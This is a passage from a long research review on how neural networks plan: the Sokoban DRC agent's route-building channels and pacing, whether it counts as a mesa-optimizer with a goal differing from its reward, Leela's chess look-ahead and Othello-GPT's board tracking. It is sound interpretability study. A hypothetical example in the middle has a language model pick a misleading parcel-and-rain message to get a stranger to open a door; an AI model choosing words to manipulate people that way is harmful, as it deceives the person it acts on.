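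Pacing could serve the same purpose. The agent loses 0.6 points by walking a six-step loop and earns ten by finishing a level. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the loop increases the agent's expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points, which is plausible when the agent has no complete plan.

The researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, and most of these loops began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they then compared the box plans during loops with plans at the same point in other episodes. The plan scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a loop, compared with 68 in the other episodes. It improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60. The routes also grew faster, by about two squares per step instead of 1.4.

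This comparison matches the time step but not the quality of the plan. Plans at the start of a loop are worse, so they have more room to improve and might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight ahead.

The interventions are more convincing. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more, which suggests that the loop had contributed little besides time in those levels.

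They also retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing. The agent still lost 0.1 points for each move, and it lost between 0.05 and 0.1 for doing nothing, depending on the version. If loops are a way of waiting, the agent should replace them with the new action when that action has a smaller penalty. As the penalty shrank, the agent chose the new action more often, while the total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed about the same or fell slightly. The networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

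These results show that training favours pacing because it gives the network time to compute. It is less clear that the pacing is "purposeful", as Taufeeque and colleagues call it. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a loop, and it scored only 31, compared with 13 for a probe that always gives the same answer. The network may not represent that it is pacing. Perhaps it doesn't strongly favour any push until the routes have formed, so the agent wanders, and training preserved the habit because it prevented mistakes. The network would then gain time without having a mechanism for deciding when to wait.

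Not every loop or extra thinking step is useful. About a quarter of the early loops remained after six thinking steps, and some of these may be accidental. Success on medium levels dropped slightly when the agent had more than 16 thinking steps. In one level, the agent found a longer solution with thinking time than without it.

A network must carry information from one step to the next to benefit from waiting, but it can have a plan without doing so. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which carries no information between steps. Their probe predicted the ResNet's future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5, almost as high as for the DRC. The plan formed from layer to layer within a single pass and didn't improve from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues also steered their own ResNet with probe vectors, though they had to make the vectors four times as strong.

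### Larger boards

The DRC was trained only on ten-by-ten boards, counting the outer walls. Its convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the final part, which turns the hidden state into an action, accepts only the original size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this final part with simple probes that read the next action at each square, and combined the probes' outputs into one choice. They did not retrain the layers that hold the plan.

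The replacement picks the right action only about 78% of the time on medium levels of the original size. The researchers also tested the network on a public collection of human-designed levels, many with more than four boxes. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than ten squares in both directions, and 221 of the 486 that fit within the original size. Since it failed more than half of the levels that fit, size can't be the only difficulty. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, and one of them required 128 thinking steps.

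The network must have learned a way of building routes that works on unfamiliar boards, because a fixed set of routes for ten-by-ten boards could not have produced these solutions. It still could not solve most of the large levels.

To find the limit, the researchers made simple levels in which the only way to the targets zigzags through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and none of the larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the way. More thinking time therefore helps only up to a certain length of route. Taufeeque and colleagues later got the same network to solve a 40 by 40 level by strengthening the connections that extend its routes, which suggests that it had been unable to keep a very long route stable.

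## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and does it pursue a goal?

The Sokoban network builds a route for each box by growing short segments from the box and from a target until they meet. Negative values spread back from walls and erase segments that lead nowhere, and the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the other. Researchers understand this mechanism better than anything yet found in Leela. They have given different answers about whether it amounts to search, and whether it gives the network a goal of its own depends heavily on how one defines a goal.

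Taufeeque and colleagues describe the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which goes beyond probes and examines the weights that connect the network's channels. The full title of the paper's first version, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), included the terms "learned search" and "value function", but the title of the 2026 revision includes neither.

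### Channels that hold routes

DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand. Twenty channels store future box pushes, each for one direction. If a "box-right" channel has a high activation at some square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These are the 59 *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, eight carry the next action, and 21 could not be interpreted.

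To check the labels, the researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box channels, the reconstruction had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations. When they used only the current board, the correlation fell to 0.21, so most of what the reconstruction captured was about the agent's later moves.

A map with one arrow per square can't show two boxes crossing the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will soon cross a square to the right and a second box will later cross it downwards. The long-term "down" channel is active at that square well in advance, while the short-term "down" channel is inactive. After the first box has crossed, the "down"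 move passes into the short-term channel.

The transfer depends on how a channel computes its activation *h* at each square. Leaving out some older stored information, the formula is roughly

*h* = *o* · tanh(μ + *i* · *j*)

Here μ is a constant, and the network recomputes *i*, *j* and *o* from the board, the layer below and its own previous activations. The value of *j* lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the signal gets through. While the push to the right is still to come, the short-term "right" channel holds *j* near zero in the short-term "down" channel, which blocks the signal from the long-term channel. When the push is over, *j* rises and the signal gets through. The formula is a simplification, and the network performs worse with it. It solved 21% fewer levels when the researchers replaced the older information with its average at the start of every step.

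### Growing a route from both ends

When a box sits in open space with its target below it and to the right, it can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally long.

The network first marks a few squares near the beginning and end of both routes. It can do this almost at once because its input weights detect a box or a target several squares away. These weights activate the "down" channel on squares below the box and the "right" channel on squares to its right. Near the target, they activate "down" on squares above it and "right" on squares to its left, because a box pushed that way from those squares would reach it.

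The network then fills in the gaps by passing activation between neighbouring squares through *kernels*, tables of weights that each cover a three-by-three patch. Some kernels extend a segment in a straight line. If "down" is active at one square, a forward kernel raises "down" at the square below, and a backward kernel raises it at the square above. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from "down" at one square to "right" at the next. The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a segment tends to go straight until something blocks it.

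The kernels alone would extend a segment past the target or into a wall. Input weights and channels that mark targets and other fixed features prevent this by adding negative values at those squares.

Each convolution can extend a segment by only one square. But the network has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers, so a segment can grow by more than one square per step. On a 20 by 20 level, segments reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

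Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode how a push changes a box's position. A full transition model of Sokoban would also represent the rest of the board after the push, including where the agent now stands and which other boxes are in the way. The network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole future board.

### Erasing a route that fails

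The same kernels let the network back out of a dead end. In the 20 by 20 level, the segment growing backward from the target comes to a junction where it could go straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so it goes straight, reaches a wall, turns and runs into a second wall.

At the second wall, the activation becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels pass on negative values as readily as positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the segment to the junction and weakens the direction that had been selected there. The other branch can then grow until it meets the segment coming from the box.

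The researchers tested this explanation by forcing the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and its planned route went through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for similar events, in which part of a route lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

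This result also strengthens Bush and colleagues' argument, which they based on routes changing when they added a wall. In the junction example, a wall changes a choice several squares away, and the researchers know how the wall's effect reaches that square.

### Choosing between two good routes

In the open-space case, the box has two complete routes, and no wall rules either one out. "Down" and "right" are both active on the box's square, but the agent can push the box in only one of those directions.

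The short-term channels settle this by inhibiting one another. Each direction reinforces itself and subtracts from the other directions at the same square. If *a*<sub>k</sub> is the activation for direction *k*, the contribution to its next value is roughly

*s* · *a*<sub>k</sub> − *u* · Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>

By the end of training, *s* averages about 0.5 and *u* about 0.2. As a rough illustration, suppose "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.55. Their contributions are then 0.19 and 0.155, so the lead of "down" grows from 9% to 23%, and it keeps growing each time the network repeats the calculation. In the example, "down" wins by the end of the second step because its self-reinforcement is slightly stronger than that of "right".

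When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that inhibition between the channels selects the route, although it comes from a level designed to show the effect. The long-term channels aren't part of this competition, so the network can keep a move planned for later at a square where it will first make a different move.

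The network must then turn the chosen route into a move by the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies the "down" route into the agent's channels, shifted up by one square. Those channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and another four spread it across the board, where the final part of the network uses it. After each step, input weights detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes and delete the move just made.

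### How much this explains

To test whether the network needs this mechanism to play well, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that groups of channels had carried over from earlier steps.

| Channels that lose their memory | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because removing more channels could do more harm whatever they contain. In that comparison, forgetting in path channels does about four times as much harm. But the 10.5% is too large to ignore, and the researchers say that some of the channels they couldn't interpret seem to matter on harder levels.

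Editing the box channels directly had a best-case success rate of 86.3%. Together with the memory test, this result supports the view that the routes in the path channels drive the agent's play.

An explanation passes a stricter test if it helps someone repair the network. The original network solves the 20 by 20 junction level but fails on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. On the 40 by 40 version, the researchers saw that a route's activation faded as the route grew and did not get past 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where its kernels never had to sustain activation along a longer route. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by about 1.2 let the network solve the 40 by 40 version. The same change raised the limit on the zigzag levels from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25.

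The repair worked without retraining, and it worked better than scaling up all the network's weights or only the kernels of the path channels. When the scaling factor was too large, the route got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. The network uses the same kernels to extend routes and to erase bad ones, so it isn't surprising that strengthening them can upset the balance between the two.

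Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of DRC(3,3) from different random starting points and also found short-term channels, long-term channels and extension kernels in all four. Most also showed the clear pattern of inhibition between directions, which had formed in the main network after 19 million of its two billion training steps. But all five networks have the same design, and the researchers warn that a transformer or another kind of network might learn something different. Leela is a transformer, and nobody has described its look-ahead in as much detail.

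The description of kernels as extending a route by one square partly reflects an average. When the researchers displayed the individual kernels between "down" channels, most did not show this pattern. The explanation also doesn't cover some of the network's behavior. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

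### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues compared the network's method to a parallel form of *bidirectional search*, in which a program works forward from the starting point and backward from the goal until the two meet. They based this on the decoded routes, in which segments grew from boxes and from targets, many of them at the same time. Routes formed even when the researchers left the agent off the board. Later analysis of the extension kernels confirmed that this two-way growth is built into the weights.

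In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with low confidence. One reason was that they could not find a value for each plan. They trained probes to reproduce the output of the value head, which predicts how much reward the agent will still collect. Probes that read a whole layer explained about 98% or more of the variation. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41% and 79%, and when the researchers looked at these readings on the board, they saw no sign of separate values for separate routes. The whole-layer probes had probably just counted the squares the agent was going to step on, since that number nearly determines the remaining reward.

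The other reason was a comparison with A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of positions A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. This is poor evidence against search in general, because A* examines positions one after another while the network extends many segments at once. Even if both search, different levels might be hard for each.

The later work supplies some of what was missing by showing that the network can represent two routes for the same box at once, and that it keeps one and suppresses the other. The experiments therefore show two parts of search as the group defines it, generating plans and selecting one. Whether the network also evaluates the plans' outcomes depends on what the activations measure.

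A segment's strength gives a rough indication of whether a route can work, because an obstacle weakens the segment and a connection to a box or a target strengthens it. When both routes work, as in the open-space example, a small built-in preference for "down" decides between them, regardless of how either would turn out.

The experiments give good evidence that the network does something like search over routes for a single box. Whether a level can be solved may also depend on the order in which the boxes are moved. A conventional program would work out the board that each order leads to and compare the results, but nothing in the known mechanism does this. The 2024 paper describes a level in which the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target, and likens this to the Sussman anomaly, a classic problem for planning programs that treat the parts of a goal separately. A network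 that mostly plans box by box could easily get stuck this way, but one that handled the whole board as one problem should not.

### The claim that it is a mesa-optimizer

The possibility that networks have hidden goals motivated this research from the start. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post from the research organisation FAR AI about its first Sokoban paper, describes the work as a step towards automatically detecting mesa-optimizers and changing their goals. A small network that was clearly a mesa-optimizer would let researchers practise on a case they could check.

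Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that an agentic mesa-optimizer exists, citing the network's internal planning and what they call its learned value function. Some researchers had already applied the term "mesa-optimizer" to transformers that perform linear regression on examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider that "hardly agentic". The DRC is a better candidate for an agentic mesa-optimizer because it acts in an environment over many steps and its plans concern what happens there.

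They also argue that the network's objective differs from what training rewarded. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal routes, and it usually does. To find out why, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target and wrote most of both routes into the network's hidden state. When only the last two squares of each route were missing, the network chose the longer route, because its final stretch reached the target with a higher activation. The network chose the shorter route when the longer one was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two.

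The path channels therefore don't seem to represent route length. Short routes win in normal play because they have fewer squares to fill in and so connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues read this as a learned objective that differs harmlessly from the reward, but it can also be read as an objection to their claim. The network acts as if it preferred to save steps, yet nothing in the channels that choose the route represents the number of steps. If one apparent preference can come from the speed of a process, others might too. Routes lead to targets because certain weights start route segments there, and the network's apparent goal of putting boxes on targets may be nothing more than this.

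The value head estimates expected reward but does not choose the route. Its estimate falls as the remaining path gets longer, so it reflects the penalty for each step. But the estimate is computed from the hidden state after the network has planned, and it does not feed back into the path channels. A conventional search program, by contrast, uses its estimate of how good a plan is to decide whether to choose it.

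The DRC is a mesa-optimizer by the definition in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues. They define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimises a goal and is itself the product of an optimiser, in this case the training process. They are more cautious about the value function, which they say they can "sort of" identify.

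Hubinger and colleagues defined the term more strictly when they introduced it, requiring an optimizer's search to be guided by an explicitly represented objective. The DRC searches at least in part, since it generates and selects routes for single boxes, but it is doubtful that it explicitly represents an objective. Its activations are hard to count as scores because they mix whether a route works, how quickly it connected and which direction has the stronger kernel. The marked targets are not clearly an objective either, since a mark that shows where a target is doesn't by itself represent that boxes ought to be there.

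A looser definition would also admit an earlier maze-solving network from the same line of research, so meeting it would tell us little about whether a system might pursue an unwanted goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work done at FAR AI in early 2023, describes a small network that finds the path between two points in a maze. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spread both marks until only the path between the endpoints remains positive. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but says that its range of possible goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable networks. The DRC does considerably more, since it handles several boxes, reserves moves for later and backs out of routes that fail, but the two mechanisms have a good deal in common.

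The DRC is best described as a planner whose aim is mostly built into the way it plans. This makes it useful for studying how a network can learn to plan without being programmed to. It is weaker evidence about the danger that the term "mesa-optimizer" was coined for, in which a network applies a general ability to plan to an objective its developers never intended. Stronger evidence would be that changing a represented objective made the same machinery plan for something else. For example, an edit might make the network keep boxes off targets, or gather them in one part of the board, while it still found workable routes. Making it treat an ordinary floor square as a target would not be enough, because that would only change where a box should go. If the network does represent an objective for the whole level, it is most likely to be in the parts of its computation that remain unexplained,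 especially how it decides which box to push next.

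## When is a plan over outputs also a plan over outcomes?

A plan over outputs is also a plan over outcomes when the starting position and the rules determine what every output will do. This is always true in Sokoban, and in chess once we know the opponent's replies. Reading a future move from a network's activations therefore can't show whether the network represents something it will output or something that will happen. For a language model, outputs and outcomes can differ completely, because the same sentence may affect one reader, not affect another, or never reach anyone.

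### One plan, two descriptions

Sokoban is deterministic, and the agent sees the whole board. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the board at step *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the direction the agent chooses, the rules give the next board:

*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

In Sokoban, the list of directions and the series of boards carry almost the same information. The starting board and the directions determine every board that follows. Two successive boards are enough to tell which way the agent went, except when it steps into a wall or a stuck box, which leaves the board unchanged whatever the direction.

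In chess, a player's own moves don't determine the later positions, because the opponent moves in between. But in the knight puzzle, Black has only one legal reply, so "knight to g6, then rook to h4" fixes the final position, with Black checkmated. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with a fairly obvious reply, which brings the rest of their puzzles close to this case. When their probe predicts h4, it could be decoding either a move that the network will output two turns later or the square where a rook will stand.

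Interventions have the same problem. Overwriting h4 removes both kinds of information, and steering the Sokoban agent onto a longer route changes both its steps and the resulting boards.

A simple probe can't apply the rules of a game, so it may find one description of a plan and miss another that carries the same information. In the DRC, probes could easily decode the direction of each box push but could barely decode the agent's actions in time order. This difference is evidence about the form in which the network stores its plan, and such comparisons are the main way to make progress on the question within the games.

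### Preferring a text and preferring a world

Let *x* be a sequence of tokens. A system with a preference over text scores each sequence by some function *U*(*x*) and picks one with a high score. A system with a preference over the world scores states of the world, *w*, by a function *U*(*w*). It has to judge a text by the states the text would bring about:

*V*(*x*) = Σ<sub>w</sub> *P*(*w* | do(*x*)) · *U*(*w*)

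Here *P*(*w* | do(*x*)) is the probability of state *w* if the system produces *x*. In Sokoban this probability is 1 for one series of boards and 0 for all others, so the sum has one nonzero term.

The value *V*(*x*) is a function of the text, so as long as each text keeps the same effects, a preference over texts could lead to exactly the same choices as a preference over outcomes. The two preferences lead to different choices only when the effects change, which should cause a system that chooses by outcomes, but not one that chooses by the text alone, to choose a different text. In chess and Sokoban, the rules determine each move's effects, and the rules stay the same throughout training and in nearly every test.

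The "do" distinguishes producing a text from coming across it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model learns from records of the expert's choices and then has to choose without being told where the prize is. In the records, every choice led to a prize, so *P*(prize | box 1) = 1. But if the model opens box 1 itself, its choice is a guess, so *P*(prize | do(box 1)) = ½. A model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it will assign probability 1 to a prize whichever box it opens.

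The gap disappears if the model can see where the prize is, because its choice then gives it no new information about the boxes. Chess and Sokoban are mostly like this, since the whole position is visible. Over several moves, however, a chess result can also depend on what the player has foreseen, which the position doesn't show. Players who sacrifice a queen have usually seen how to continue, so the sacrifice may be followed by a win more often in recorded games than it would be for a player who copied it without understanding why.

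Text leaves out far more, because writers know things about their surroundings, their readers and themselves that they don't write down. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

### A rhyme and a door

Suppose a language model is completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It might choose "rabbit" as the last word of the next line, then choose the words before it to fit. This is planning, and its goal concerns only the text. Anyone can check the rhyme by reading *x*, without knowing whether a rabbit exists or the poem has a reader.

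In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning for a later token if one of its internal features promotes that token, and if subtracting the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task where earlier researchers had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because all three effects are changes in the text, a model could pass the test on every line it writes without representing any effect on a reader.

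Now suppose the model is choosing a message to get someone to open a closed door. It could write "Please open the door" or "Your parcel is out here and it's starting to rain". Say the request would work 30% of the time and the message about the parcel 80%. If *U*(*w*) is 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise, the messages have values of 0.3 and 0.8, and the model should write about the parcel. If it turns out that the person isn't expecting a parcel and distrusts strangers who mention one, the value of the parcel message might fall to 0.1, and the model should switch to the request.

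A third sentence, "Thanks for opening the door," shows why the "do" is needed. People mostly write it after someone has opened the door, so in recorded text it is strong evidence that the door is open. A system that chose the sentence with the highest *P*(open | *x*) might thank the reader without getting the door opened.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. The agent intended to cause the outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose "Good morning" were guaranteed to open the door. If the model wrote about the parcel only to get the door open, "Good morning" would work just as well. If it wrote about the parcel because messages left at doors often mention parcels, the guarantee would make no difference.

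The test also separates an intended outcome from one that the agent merely foresees. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he could have the money without it, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. A network may likewise represent a consequence accurately without choosing anything for its sake, so finding the representation is only part of the evidence of intent.

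An agent can have several reasons for the same output. A model that ranks messages both by whether they get the door opened and by how informative they are might still rank "Good morning" lower when the door is guaranteed to open. Ward and colleagues handle this by guaranteeing a set of outcomes together and requiring that no smaller set would be enough.

The test applies whether the outcome is inside or outside the text, so it would also count the rhyme as intended if the model stopped preparing for "rabbit" once someone else was certain to supply the word. To detect world-directed planning, researchers have to choose an outcome outside the text. They also have to be careful how they tell the model that the outcome is guaranteed. If they put this in the prompt, the model may write "Good morning" simply because a person in that situation would. The purely behavioural version of the test matches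 the version based on an agent's beliefs and preferences only if the agent adapts optimally to such changes, and trained networks often don't.

The test is hard to apply to chess and Sokoban. Testing whether Leela moves the knight to bring about the mate would require a guarantee that some quiet move also led to mate, which the rules of chess don't provide.

### Where the games pull the two apart

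The games come closest to separating outputs from outcomes when a network represents an event that it never outputs. Both chess and Sokoban have possible examples.

In Sokoban, the DRC outputs only the agent's steps. Bush and colleagues trained one probe for the agent's actions and another for their effects on the boxes. The box plan is easier to read than the agent plan and, on hard levels, far more effective to edit. A box's route also leaves much of the agent's output undecided, since the agent may reach the box by several paths.

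The DRC has channels devoted to its output, and when Taufeeque and colleagues edited them, the agent took the intended action in about 99% of cases. But these channels hold only the next action, while the path channels for box pushes represent pushes up to 50 steps ahead. Over long distances, then, the network keeps track of where the boxes and the agent will go, and it works out each output just before acting.

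In Sokoban, a box moves down exactly when the agent, standing above it, steps down. Taufeeque and colleagues report that an active path channel indicates that a box on that square will move in a given direction, and also causes the network to choose that direction as its action. A "down" channel could therefore hold a prediction about the box or an instruction to press "down" when a box is there. The network also builds routes backward from the targets, where boxes should end up, which favours the prediction. A version of Sokoban with conveyor belts would be a better test. If a network trained on it used the same "right" channel for boxes that the agent pushes and boxes that a belt carries, the channel would represent the movement of the box.

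In chess, the opponent's move should be the clearest case of planning over outcomes, because the player has to expect it but doesn't choose it. However, the evidence is weakest for these moves. Cruz's probes find information in Leela about the opponent's replies, but patching hasn't shown that the network uses it.

Even with better evidence, it would be hard to tell whether a network is anticipating an event or only an output. Jenner and colleagues describe how Leela's input labels the pieces "player" and "opponent" instead of white and black, and how the program rotates the board so that the side to move is always in the same place. The network can therefore choose moves for either side, and its training games came from self-play. When Leela represents an opponent's reply, that reply is an event in the game, but it is also roughly what Leela would output from the other side. A language model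 trained on conversations similarly learns to predict both speakers. If it represents the answer "I'm coming to open the door", it may be anticipating a person's action or only the next line of a dialogue.

The remaining candidate for an outcome is the effect a move has on the position. For example, a rook that moves to h4 then attacks squares along the h-file, but nobody outputs that fact. Leela's choice often depends on connections in its piece-movement heads that lead out of the square where its next piece will land, which suggests that the network uses such facts. This is the best evidence from chess that a network represents outcomes.

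But in the puzzles used for that experiment, the player moves again on the 5th move, so the connections may have carried information about a later output. Puzzles that end in checkmate on the 3rd move would avoid this problem, since no output follows the mate. If cutting the same connections still spoiled the network's choice of 1st move in these puzzles, the information they carried would have to concern the final position, or at least a learned association between that position and winning.

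### What training asked for

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the DRC on reward with an actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely if the reward is higher than the value head predicted. Nearly all of the reward depends on the board, and only the penalty for each step depends on the number of outputs. Training therefore selected the network for the effects of its outputs, but did not necessarily give it a represented goal.

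Leela's policy network learned in a way that is much closer to how language models learn from text. If *v*(*m*) is the share of visits that an earlier version's search gave to move *m*, and π(*m*) is the probability that the policy gives it, training reduces the cross-entropy

*L* = −Σ<sub>m</sub> *v*(*m*) · ln π(*m*)

A language model learning from text minimises the same quantity, except that the target puts all its probability on the token that came next. Training did not reward Leela's policy for winning. Its predictions didn't affect the games it learned from, just as a language model's predictions don't change a book in its training data.

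The process that Leela learned to predict, however, does evaluate outcomes. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*m*) + *c* · *P*(*m*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*m*))

*Q*(*m*) is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P*(*m*) is the probability that the guiding network gave the move before the search, *N*(*m*) is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and, out of 100 visits, a natural-looking move has had 60 and a sacrifice only 5. The natural move had a prior probability of 60% and has an average value of 0.1, so it scores about 0.25. The sacrifice had a prior of 5%, but the positions beyond it average 0.9, so it scores about 1.03 and gets the next visit.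 Over many visits, the search comes to favor moves that lead to good positions, and it scores a checkmate exactly, without using the network.

Leela's policy therefore predicts the choices of a process that selects moves for their consequences. Training it to predict was enough to make it use future moves internally, whatever the exact mechanism. This counts against the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't learn to plan because its training never rewarded a plan. People choose many of their words for their effects, so a model that tracks what a writer is trying to achieve can predict the next words better.

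The comparison is weaker because Leela's policy shares its layers with the value head. Training the value head directly pushed those layers to represent the results of games, and the policy could use whatever they learned. Repeating the patching experiments on a chess network trained without a value head would show how much the look-ahead depends on this training.

Text also differs from search results in ways that limit what Leela can show about language models. Every search that Leela learned to imitate aimed to win, and the board contained nearly all the information the search used. Writers have many different aims and seldom state them. To predict both a swindler's letter and a doctor's, a language model may have to represent each writer's goal as a fact about that writer, without either goal governing what the model does elsewhere. No experiment on Leela could distinguish the goal of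 the search it imitates from a goal of its own, because both would always favour the same moves.

A model of human writers can also inherit the mistake from the example with the boxes. Someone who writes "Come in, the door's unlocked" has usually checked the door, but a model may learn to produce the sentence in the right context even though it has no door to check. World-directed planning requires a model to predict the effects of its own text, and it could get these wrong while predicting recorded text very well.

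Many current language models are trained with reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. Sandmann and colleagues compare one common form of it to Leela's training. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely. One difference is that Leela's search uses what it discovers to update its estimates of earlier moves, so it can come to favor a move that started with a low probability. Separately sampled chains reach a correct solution only as often as the model already tends to write one.

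Reward of this kind can depend on the text alone, *U*(*x*), or on an outcome in the world, *U*(*w*). A program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution scores only the text. If the reward depends on whether a customer accepts an offer or a person opens a door, it depends on the world, and the model's training is closer to the DRC's than to Leela's.

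## What have networks trained to predict text been found to track and plan?

Networks trained to predict text can track a world that the text only implies, and some of them choose words to set up a later word. The best evidence comes from the board game Othello for tracking and from rhymes for planning. In nearly every experiment so far, the planned item is a word, a sound or a topic, so the results are about planning what to write. Some small models also seem to represent future steps through a graph described in their prompt, but nobody has shown that they use this information to choose the current step.

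### A board behind a list of moves

Leela and the DRC both receive the board as input. A network that reads only a record of the moves is closer to a language model, because it has to infer the position from those moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, Othello-GPT. They took the idea from earlier work in which language models trained on lists of chess moves learned to predict legal moves and appeared to track the board. That work did not examine the models' internals.

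In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colours determine which moves are legal, but a transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as A4, and not the colour changes, which can happen to the same disc several times.

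Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree. This copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen, so memorising games can't explain its success.

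Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Probes with an extra layer were wrong for only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on a network with random parameters. But the extra layer lets a probe do some computing itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board.

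Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. These probes were right for 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white never did better than 75%. The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both. Othello-GPT learned this labelling in training, while Leela's developers built it into the network's input.

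Nanda and colleagues also edited the board inside the network. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations in every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal one it missed. These are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 positions:

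| Edit | No intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In Li and colleagues' original experiments, the predictions followed the edited board even when no legal game could have produced it.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. Many discs still have their original colour, so some of the board is easy to predict without following the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that ignores every colour change, and the evidence for the finding is strongest when the labels are relative to the player. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

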